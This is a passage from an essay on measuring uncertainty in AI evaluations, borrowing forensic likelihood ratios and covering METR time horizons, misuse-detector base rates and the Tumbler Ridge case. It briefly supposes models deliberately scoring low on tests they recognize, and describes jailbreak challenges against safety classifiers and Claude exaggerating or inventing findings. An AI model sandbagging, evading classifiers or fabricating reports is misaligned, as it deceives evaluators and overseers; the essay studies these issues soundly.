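The calculations so far treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. But many tests contain groups of related questions, such as ten about the same failed experiment, and a model that misunderstands the experiment may get all ten wrong. Fingerprint studies have the same problem when one careless examiner makes several of the errors.

Suppose the 100 questions behind the score of 83 came in 20 groups of five, and answers within a group had a correlation of 0.5. For groups of equal size *m* with correlation *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), which here is √3, or about 1.7. The 100 questions then provide only as much information as 33 unrelated ones, and the Wilson interval widens from 74–89 percent to about 67–92 percent.

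Miller found effects of this size in real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, and its standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10 percent. Since evaluators can't tell in advance how much the grouping will matter, they should report the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

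Repeated runs form groups too. An evaluator who ran 100 questions six times can't treat the results as 600 independent answers.

Even Miller's correction can fail on small tests, because it also relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* instead uses a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate. A mixed model can do much the same. For example, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which compared language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, included a random effect for each paper.

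### Errors from the grader and the set-up

Adding questions doesn't remove a grader's systematic errors, and correcting for those errors widens the interval. In the earlier example, the grader fails 10 percent of right answers and passes 5 percent of wrong ones, so the correction divides the standard error by 0.85, which makes it 18 percent larger.

The grader's error rates are themselves uncertain, and this matters most for low scores. With that grader, a reported score of 6 percent meant a true score of about 1 percent. But if the evaluators checked only 100 wrong answers by hand to estimate that the grader marks 5 percent of wrong answers as correct, the real rate could plausibly be 2 percent, and the model's true score would then be 4.5 percent.

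Variation in the set-up is harder to express as an interval, because evaluators choose their prompts and tools rather than drawing them at random. They can try several set-ups and report each score. The highest-scoring set-up matters most for misuse, since an attacker would keep whatever worked. However, the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high, so evaluators should rerun that set-up on new questions.

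### METR's time horizons

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR has the model attempt a set of tasks several times each, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve:

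Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons, and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A company that had decided to add safeguards at 40 hours could not have used this result to show that the model was below the threshold.

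Cotra, who works at METR, blames the wide interval on a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice as long as any task in the test. The model also failed on few tasks, which left little data for estimating an upper limit. Adding long tasks does help. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number of long ones, the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

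METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from its own data, first of groups of similar tasks, then of tasks and then of attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals therefore account for grouping. In a March analysis, METR (2026) named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The intervals leave out several other sources, which the analysis estimated separately:

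| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Usually small, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |

METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave estimates within the published intervals. But most of them lower the estimate, so their effects might add up, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out.

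One omission has the opposite effect. METR bases its human times only on successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The trend was more robust than the individual estimates, with the doubling time changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

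Newer models have made the shortage of long tasks worse. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

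### What no interval covers

Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and experts tend to write questions that they can grade. If those questions don't reflect what an attacker has to do, adding more of them will narrow the margin of error without making the score a better measure of the attacker's task. In Active Site's laboratory trial, models with high benchmark scores gave novices no large advantage, and more written questions would not have revealed this.

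An interval also doesn't account for weak elicitation. If a model fails all 300 attempts with a plain prompt, the upper bound on its success rate with that prompt is 1 percent. If better tools would raise the success rate to 30 percent, another thousand attempts with the plain prompt would make the evaluators more confident in the low estimate but wouldn't bring it closer to 30 percent.

An interval also applies only to the model the evaluators tested. In January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Cotra forecast that month that the record at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March, the record was already 12 hours, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

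## How strongly does a result support one answer over another?

A board that reads "60 percent, give or take 5" still has to decide how strongly that score favors "this model is dangerous" over "it is not". Many forensic scientists answer this kind of question with the likelihood ratio, which DNA-mixture programs also use. It is how many times more probable a result is if one proposition is true than if its rival is.

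In the FBI and Ames study, firearms examiners reported an identification for 76.6 percent of the bullets from the same gun and 0.7 percent of those from different guns. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 109 in favor of the same gun. A ratio of 1 would favor neither possibility. An inconclusive answer has a ratio of about 0.3, so it favors different guns.

### Updating the odds

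Bayes' rule shows how a likelihood ratio should change a person's beliefs:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a proposition are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the other evidence in a case makes the odds 1 to 4 that the suspect's pistol fired the bullet, a probability of 20 percent. An identification with a ratio of 109 raises the odds to about 27 to 1, or 96 percent. If the police had picked the pistol at random from a thousand that might have fired the bullet, the prior odds would be 1 to 999. The same identification would then raise the probability to only about 10 percent.

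In 1977 the statistician Dennis Lindley laid the groundwork for dividing this calculation so that the expert reports the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds from the rest of the case. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, explains that the expert should not give the probability that two items share a source, because she would have to assume prior odds and so weigh evidence outside her expertise. The Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes both recommend likelihood ratios.

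An AI evaluator could divide the work with the board in the same way. She would report how strongly the test results favor one proposition about a model over another, and the board would combine this with what else it knows, such as how close the previous model came to the danger threshold.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Cuellar imagines a purse thief in a city of two million. A witness saw that he had red hair and brown eyes, and a database lists 200 residents who fit. The police charge one of them. An innocent resident has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting the description, so the prosecutor tells the jury that the defendant has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. But 199 other residents fit too, so if the description is the only evidence, the chance that he is guilty is 1 in 200. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because prior odds of 1 to 1,999,999 multiplied by a likelihood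 ratio of about 10,000 are about 1 to 200.

The prosecutor has confused the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. People make the same mistake with an expert's likelihood ratio when they treat it as the final odds, which is right only if the prior odds were even. The mistake is largest when the test looks for something rare, as a misuse detector usually does.

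### From a raw score to a ratio

Most programs that compare voices or writing styles produce a similarity score. A score of 0.8 can't be interpreted as evidence until someone measures how often same-source and different-source pairs get it. Converting scores into likelihood ratios is called calibration, and a good conversion produces ratios that are "well calibrated". *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) compares this property to weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance. Likewise, if a program is well calibrated, ratios of 100 occur 100 times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs.

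Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, show how the conversion works. They took two blog posts from each of 2,287 Japanese bloggers, shortened each post to about 1,000 characters, and divided the bloggers into five groups. They used some groups to train the programs, one to calibrate them and another to test them. The programs scored pairs of posts on features such as neighboring characters and comma placement, which is fairly free in Japanese.

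Ghatpande and colleagues knew which pairs in the calibration group had the same author. They used these pairs to fit a line:

log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

Here β stretches or shrinks the scores, and α shifts them so that a neutral score gives a ratio of 1. With several programs, each program's score gets its own β. Multiplying the programs' separate ratios would count the same evidence more than once, because a writer's habits affect several features together.

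The last step is to check the ratios on the test group, whose authors are also known. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-source pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the program gave each pair. The cost depends on how strongly the ratio favored the right or wrong answer:

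| Ratio for a same-source pair | Cost |
|---|---|
| 100 (right answer) | 0.01 |
| 1 (neither) | 1 |
| 1/100 (wrong answer) | 6.66 |

A program that gave every pair a ratio of 1 would have a Cllr of 1, so a value of 1 means that the program provides no useful information. A value of 0 would mean perfect performance, with unlimited support for the right answer every time. A value above 1 means that the program's ratios mislead more than they inform.

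The best single program for the Japanese blogs had a Cllr of 0.39, and the best combination reached 0.32. Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has established what counts as a good value. It depends partly on the material. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, cites a system for comparing glass fragments that reached 0.021. Another system, tested on similar glass, had a Cllr of 0.15, and 70 percent of that came from poor calibration. It separated same-source from different-source pairs quite well but gave likelihood ratios of the wrong size.

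An absurd ratio can also have almost no effect on Cllr if the ratio favors the right answer. For one pair of posts by the same blogger, the best combination gave a ratio of about 10²⁸, which Ghatpande and colleagues call implausibly large even for DNA evidence, yet it barely changed Cllr. A comparison of 2,287 bloggers cannot show that a coincidence is that rare. The largest ratio that wrongly favored shared authorship was only about 65, so a court would have much better grounds for relying on a ratio of 50 from this system than on one of a billion.

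As with DNA-mixture software, the known cases must resemble the case at hand. For voices, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends matching the language, length, speaking style and recording quality. An expert who compares threatening letters may find few suitable texts, and Barlow and colleagues point out that she must then choose substitutes herself, a choice others can challenge. They developed a correction that needs no calibration data and adjusts for how long and repetitive a text is. They still needed texts with known authors to test the correction, which did better than the usual calibration in about 45 percent of tests across 15 collections of texts.

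Even a well-calibrated ratio compares only the two propositions chosen. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a Czech forensic examiner ran 20 recordings for a deepfake study through software that calculates how strongly a recording favors "the same speaker" over "a different speaker". A good clone of a suspect's voice could produce a high ratio even though the suspect never spoke the words, because "a machine imitating him" was not one of the propositions.

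### Shoe marks in *R v T*

In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal considered a likelihood ratio that gave much weaker support. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because of shoe marks at the scene. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes how an expert from the Forensic Science Service compared the marks with T's Nike trainers. In the Service's database, 20 percent of shoes had the same sole pattern. The pattern was certain to match if T's shoe had made the mark and had a 0.2 probability of matching if another shoe had, so the ratio was 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The expert assumed that half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Once he included size and damage, the combined ratio was about 100. His report left out the calculation and gave only the corresponding phrase from the Service's scale, "moderate" support.

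Under cross-examination he cited national sales figures instead. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over roughly ten years, and shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. Taken at face value, those figures would raise the ratio for the pattern from 5 to about 380.

The court allowed T's appeal. It objected that the expert had hidden his method and that the jury had heard figures less favorable to T than those behind the report. It also held that footwear data were too unreliable for any such formula, and that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base.

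One of the court's reasons for dismissing the database was mistaken, namely that it contained only 8,122 shoes when people buy some 42 million a year. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part III)* (2012) explains that the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of a much larger population. If the database were a random sample of the right shoes, the ratio of 5 would have a 95 percent interval of only about 4.8 to 5.2.

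The harder problem is deciding which shoes to use for comparison. Redmayne and colleagues argue that the database may have been better than national sales figures because it contained suspects' shoes, and people who leave marks at crime scenes presumably buy different trainers from other people. The choice between the two sources changed the ratio about 75-fold, so an interval that covered only sampling error would have badly understated the uncertainty.

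The court suggested that an expert might say only that the shoe "could have made" the mark. Redmayne and colleagues show why this is worse with the case of Barry George, whom a jury had convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Investigators had found a particle of gunshot residue in his pocket. On appeal it emerged that such a particle was as likely to be there if he had not fired the gun as if he had. The particle could have come from the gun, but its likelihood ratio was 1, so it was no evidence against him. An expert who has to estimate both probabilities is much less likely to overlook that they are equal.

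In a 2013 judgment published by The National Archives, the court ruled that experts could give an opinion on DNA findings without a match probability. Together, the two rulings left experts freer to give an opinion without reliable data than to show the arithmetic behind an opinion. That seems backwards, because opposing experts can check arithmetic.

### Whose ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017) of NIST raised a more basic objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Bayes' rule describes how a person should update her beliefs using her own prior odds and her own likelihood ratio. It does not justify a juror multiplying her prior odds by an expert's ratio, because that ratio depends on the expert's personal choices.

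Some of those choices resemble the ones that the division of labor leaves to the jury. "Someone else's shoe made the mark" covers many possible shoes. To calculate how probable the mark is under that proposition, the expert has to weight each possibility:

Probability of the result = sum of (weight of each scenario × probability of the result in that scenario)

The weights are themselves prior probabilities, and a juror might choose different ones.

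A case that Cuellar adapted from a real one shows how this can mislead. The police found a zipper pull in a suspect's yard that was consistent with a murdered man's jacket. There were about 5 million such pulls in the state, but nobody knew how many pulls of other kinds there were. Cuellar guessed 500 million, which gives a likelihood ratio of 101. A guess of 50 million would have given 11. The final odds that the pull came from the victim's jacket are 1 to 5 million with either guess, as long as the prior odds use the same one. This is because a smaller pool lowers the likelihood ratio but raises the prior odds that any one pull is the source. But a juror who hears only "101" doesn't know which pool the expert assumed, so she can't choose prior odds to match.

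Lund and Iyer want experts to show how much the ratio could change under different assumptions. The expert starts with strict assumptions, relaxes them step by step, and at each step reports the range of ratios from models that fit the data. In one example, they compared glass from a broken window with fragments recovered from a suspect. Textbook analyses assume that measurements within one window follow a bell curve. Other curves also fitted the data, and switching between them changed the ratio substantially.

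A second example used simulated fingerprints. In 100,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the highest similarity score was 36. If a new pair scores 37, simple counting gives an infinite ratio. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores gives a finite ratio, but the size of that ratio depends on how the analyst extends the curve beyond the data. Any ratio as large as 10²⁸ comes from such an extension.

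Eleven forensic scientists and statisticians, including John Buckleton of STRmix, replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger et al., 2018). They called the objection a straw man, because nobody had proposed that jurors adopt an expert's ratio without question. The expert explains how she reached it, the lawyers cross-examine her, and the jurors accept, reject or adjust it. They also argued that there is no true ratio for hers to deviate from, since a ratio describes a state of knowledge. They agreed that testing different assumptions is good practice but thought that experts already did so. They worried that demanding perfect data would discourage experts from giving ratios but not from simply declaring a match.

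The straw-man charge is weaker now that Cuellar has recommended, in 2025, that the decision maker use the expert's ratio directly, though she acknowledged the objection. Cross-examination is also a weak safeguard when the expert's report omits the calculation, as it did in *R v T*. Gittelson and colleagues argue more convincingly from calibration. If a program's ratios have proved accurate on many known cases like the current one, a juror has good reason to rely on them even if she would have chosen different assumptions. Their worry about flat declarations is also fair, because an examiner who reports an "identification" has made assumptions too and has shown none of them.

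When there are few known cases, it is more honest to report a range than a single number. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes one for researchers who test explanations of historical events. In its example, the evidence is about 21 times as probable under the main hypothesis as under its rival if every version of the rival gets equal weight. If a critic picks the version that fits the evidence best, the figure drops to 2.73. Readers who see both numbers can tell how much the apparent strength of the evidence depends on how the versions are weighted.

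### Two propositions about a model

For some claims about an AI model, probability theory supplies both halves of the ratio. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a developer that sends a model 520 prompts and gets no harmful answers. The developer wants to show that the rate of harmful answers is 1 in 2,000 and not 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio for the higher rate against the lower one is:

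(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

The clean result barely favors the lower rate. By the same formula, bringing the ratio down to 1/10 would take about 4,600 prompts without a harmful answer, if the prompts are independent. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that results that share a flaw or shortcut provide much less evidence.

No formula gives the probability that a model will do badly on a written virology test if it would help novices in the laboratory. Evaluators would need reference models, as forensic scientists need bullets from known guns. Suppose the two propositions are that a model gives novices substantial uplift, meaning that it at least doubles the share who can complete a set of laboratory tasks, and that it does not. Suppose also that laboratory trials have sorted 40 models into the two kinds, and that all 40 then take the written test:

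| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial uplift (20 models)** | 18 | 2 |
| **No substantial uplift (20 models)** | 6 | 14 |
| **Likelihood ratio for uplift** | 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3 | 0.10 ÷ 0.70 = 1/7 |

A new model gets a low score, which is seven times as probable if the model does not give substantial uplift than if it does. A board that started with even odds should now put the chance of uplift at 1 in 8, or about 12 percent. If the board had started with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of uplift, perhaps because a similar model had helped novices, it should now put the chance at 36 percent. An executive would commit the prosecutor's fallacy by reasoning that, because only 10 percent of dangerous models get low scores, this one has only a 10 percent chance of being dangerous.

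The figure of 7 is also imprecise. With only 20 models of each kind, its 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 27.

The likelihood ratio of 7 could also be wrong if none of the reference models hid their abilities. Suppose the evaluators think that one in five models capable of substantial uplift would now recognize the test and deliberately get a low score. The probability of a low score from such a model rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1, or 28 percent, and the likelihood ratio against uplift falls to 2.5. The one in five is a scenario weight of the kind Lund and Iyer describe, and evaluators have no data from which to calculate it.

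Almost no real reference sets of this kind exist. Active Site's laboratory trial, with 153 volunteers, was too small to show which row of the table its models belong in. Forty trials of that size would need about 6,000 volunteers, and newer models would replace many of the tested ones before the trials ended. Models with planted skills could not fill the table either, because nobody would know how much they help a novice.

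Any likelihood ratio an evaluator reported for uplift today would therefore rest mostly on judgment. A University of Dundee guide to forensic uncertainty notes that doubts about the underlying science may lead an expert not to use a likelihood ratio at all. An evaluator who gives one should present it as an opinion and show its range. For example, experts might estimate that between 5 and 40 percent of dangerous models would get a low score, and between 60 and 90 percent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio against uplift could then be anywhere from 1.5 (60 divided by 40) to 18 (90 divided by 5).

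Gittelson and colleagues hold that an expert should consider how probable the evidence is under each answer, even when she can't put numbers on the two probabilities. Doing this would improve many AI safety evaluations. For example, after weak elicitation, a dangerous model might well have failed the test too, so a failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the particle in Barry George's pocket.

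## What does an alert from a misuse detector prove?

An alert can be strong evidence of misuse and still probably be wrong. Misuse is rare, so most alerts can come from harmless conversations even when the detector seldom makes mistakes.

### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

Suppose a chatbot service handles a million conversations, and 10 of them are misuse. Its detector catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9 percent, are correct.

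The detector is fairly good. An alert is 900 times as probable for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one (0.90 ÷ 0.001), a higher likelihood ratio than the roughly 109 for a firearms examiner's identification of a bullet. But before the alert, the odds of misuse were 1 to 99,999, and multiplying them by 900 raises them only to about 1 to 111. An executive who reads "0.1 percent false positives" and concludes that 99.9 percent of alerts are right commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

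The share of correct alerts depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common misuse is in the conversations tested. The same detector gives these results:

| Misuse per million conversations | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

If half of the test set were misuse, 99.9 percent of the alerts would be right. A developer could accurately report that figure for the test set, but it would provide almost no information about the developer's customers.

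The chance of a false alert is also higher for a person than for a single conversation. Someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations with the chatbot has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one false alert, if the detector's mistakes are independent of each other. They probably aren't. For example, a crime novelist may trigger alerts every week because of her work, so ten alerts are hardly stronger evidence against her than one.

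### A second look

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90 percent of real misuse and wrongly confirms 5 percent of harmless conversations, and that her errors are independent of the detector's. She will confirm about 8 of the 9 true alerts and 50 of the 1,000 false ones, so 14 percent of her confirmed cases will be misuse. If a second, equally accurate and independent reviewer checked those cases, 74 percent of the ones he confirmed would be misuse, but nearly 3 of the 10 harmful conversations would have been missed along the way.

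A reviewer's errors are seldom independent of the detector's. The harmless conversations that reach her are those that look most like misuse, such as a security consultant's request for a program that copies saved passwords. A reviewer who would wrongly confirm 5 percent of ordinary conversations might wrongly confirm 40 percent of these. Out of 1,000 false alerts, she would then confirm 400, along with the 8 true ones, and only 2 percent of her confirmed cases would be misuse. Seeing the detector's score may also sway her.

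New information helps more than another opinion on the same text. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time, which could distinguish the consultant from the thief. A developer could measure how much this helps by mixing conversations with known answers into the review queue without telling reviewers, much as Houston's crime laboratory does with fingerprints.

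But careful review takes time. At 100 million conversations a day, the detector in the example would raise about 100,000 alerts. If each took five minutes to review, the developer would need about a thousand full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read. A developer can raise the detector's threshold to get fewer alerts, but the detector will then miss more misuse.

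### The rates that developers publish

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both attack success rates and refusals in ordinary conversations for Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with making weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86 percent succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent against a protected one. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

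Those results came from an improved version. Invited attackers had earlier spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Quoting its resistance to attack alongside the later version's low refusal rate wrongly implies that one system had both.

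In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and that nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of attacks. A few of the refused conversations may have been real misuse, so the false positive rate may be slightly lower. Even with a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, a detector that caught 9 harmful conversations in a million would be right in less than 2 percent of its alerts. That may be acceptable if the classifier only blocks an answer, but it would be far too low if its alerts went straight to the police.

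OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the models o3 and o4-mini reports that a monitor would have blocked 305 of 309 unsafe conversations about biology, a catch rate of 98.7 percent. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours drawing out those conversations. For violence, OpenAI's 2026 policy lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools but gives neither a catch rate nor a false positive rate. The company hears appeals against its bans and could publish the share it reverses, although that would leave out people who never appeal.

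None of these figures is a catch rate for real misuse, which is very hard to measure because a developer has to know how much misuse its detector missed. In the example, the detector missed one harmful conversation, and reviewers would have to read the 998,991 conversations that raised no alert to find it.

### People who adapt

A catch rate measured on known attacks probably overstates how well a detector works against determined people. The attacks in a test set stay the same when the detector blocks them, but a person can notice a refusal and try something else. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the 98.7 percent did not account for people adapting, and said it also relied on human monitoring. Developers also tend to build test sets from attacks they know about and to train their detectors on similar ones. Cases from real use don't solve the problem, because the developer's files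 contain only the people it caught.

Anthropic let the public attack its classifiers for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4 percent success rate in the automated test was a poor guide to this result. If each try independently had a 4.4 percent chance of success, even an attacker who learned nothing from failure would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

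Each failed attempt gives the detector another chance to flag the attacker. This helps most if the developer bans accounts that keep trying and can recognize a banned attacker who comes back.

### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. Five of the dead were students, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

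O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed.

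The reviewers disagreed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees looked at the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leadership overruled them. O'Leary's letter does not mention this, and the FBI's fingerprint reports also left out such disagreements.

The detector correctly flagged an account that had broken the rules on violence. But a chat log is much better evidence that someone has broken a company's rules than that she will soon attack people. OpenAI's decision looks like a false negative in hindsight, but to judge the threshold fairly, an outsider would also need to know how many other users had written similar things and harmed nobody. If 5,000 accounts, including this one, had similar messages, a rule strict enough to catch this one might have sent the police to 4,999 other people, some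 of whom might have needed help or been dangerous too. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's later policy gives the number of such accounts.

OpenAI has since changed its own rules. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) reports that before the shooting, the company required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but no longer requires that the user has discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

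Her letter dates the looser criteria only to the "past several months", and Global News reported that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when they took effect. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone can write a rule that catches a case they already know about. It is harder to write one that does so without also catching many harmless people.

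Canadian politicians also want the law to change. Federal ministers threatened in February to legislate if OpenAI did not act quickly, The Logic reported. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Geist, a law professor, argues for more transparency instead of more reports to the police.

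Outsiders still know little about the conversations. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about them, and in September the commissioner ordered the company to hand it over. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose how many referrals it made in any earlier quarter, how many conversations it screened, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's looser criteria produced more referrals or better ones.

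The company wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports about two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. Reports to the police should include both sides of a conversation.

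A referral in Florida led to a conviction. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and had bought several guns. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he owned no guns.

Cases like these show that some referrals concern real threats, but we can't calculate an error rate from them. OpenAI chose which cases to mention, and nobody can observe what an arrested man would have done if the police had left him alone. It would be better to follow every referral and record whether the police found other evidence of a plan, such as a weapon or a trip to the victim's home. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing particular figures.

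### Blaming a state

Developers also make public accusations based on what they detect. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, and assessed "with high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

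The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described each stage of the attack, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, and what Claude did in it. It also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up. But it did not include the evidence connecting the attackers to China or its government, or any indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their own systems.

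Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized that omission. Indicators would have let the targets' defenders check for the same intruders and let other companies compare the intruders with groups they already track. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, since publishing such details can teach attackers how they were detected. But it could still have shown more evidence to a few outside investigators and named those who agreed with its conclusion. The day after publication, the company corrected the attack's speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

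"High confidence" covered several claims that need different evidence. Anthropic could see what the accounts asked Claude to do, so it was in a good position to say that an attack had happened and how much of it Claude had carried out. Tying the accounts to one group requires evidence that they shared infrastructure or habits. Tying the group to a government requires more, because a criminal gang or a private contractor in the same country might use the same language, tools and working hours. Such clues could have a high likelihood ratio for the group being in China rather than elsewhere, but a ratio close to 1 for it working for the state rather than for itself.

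OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) makes a narrower claim. It describes a group of banned accounts as "originating in Russia" and using ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute in Israel. It is easier to show where accounts originate than who sponsors them. Readers could check part of the case because the institute's public website contained copied and misattributed academic work, but they still had to trust OpenAI about who ran the accounts.

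### Was this recording made by a machine?

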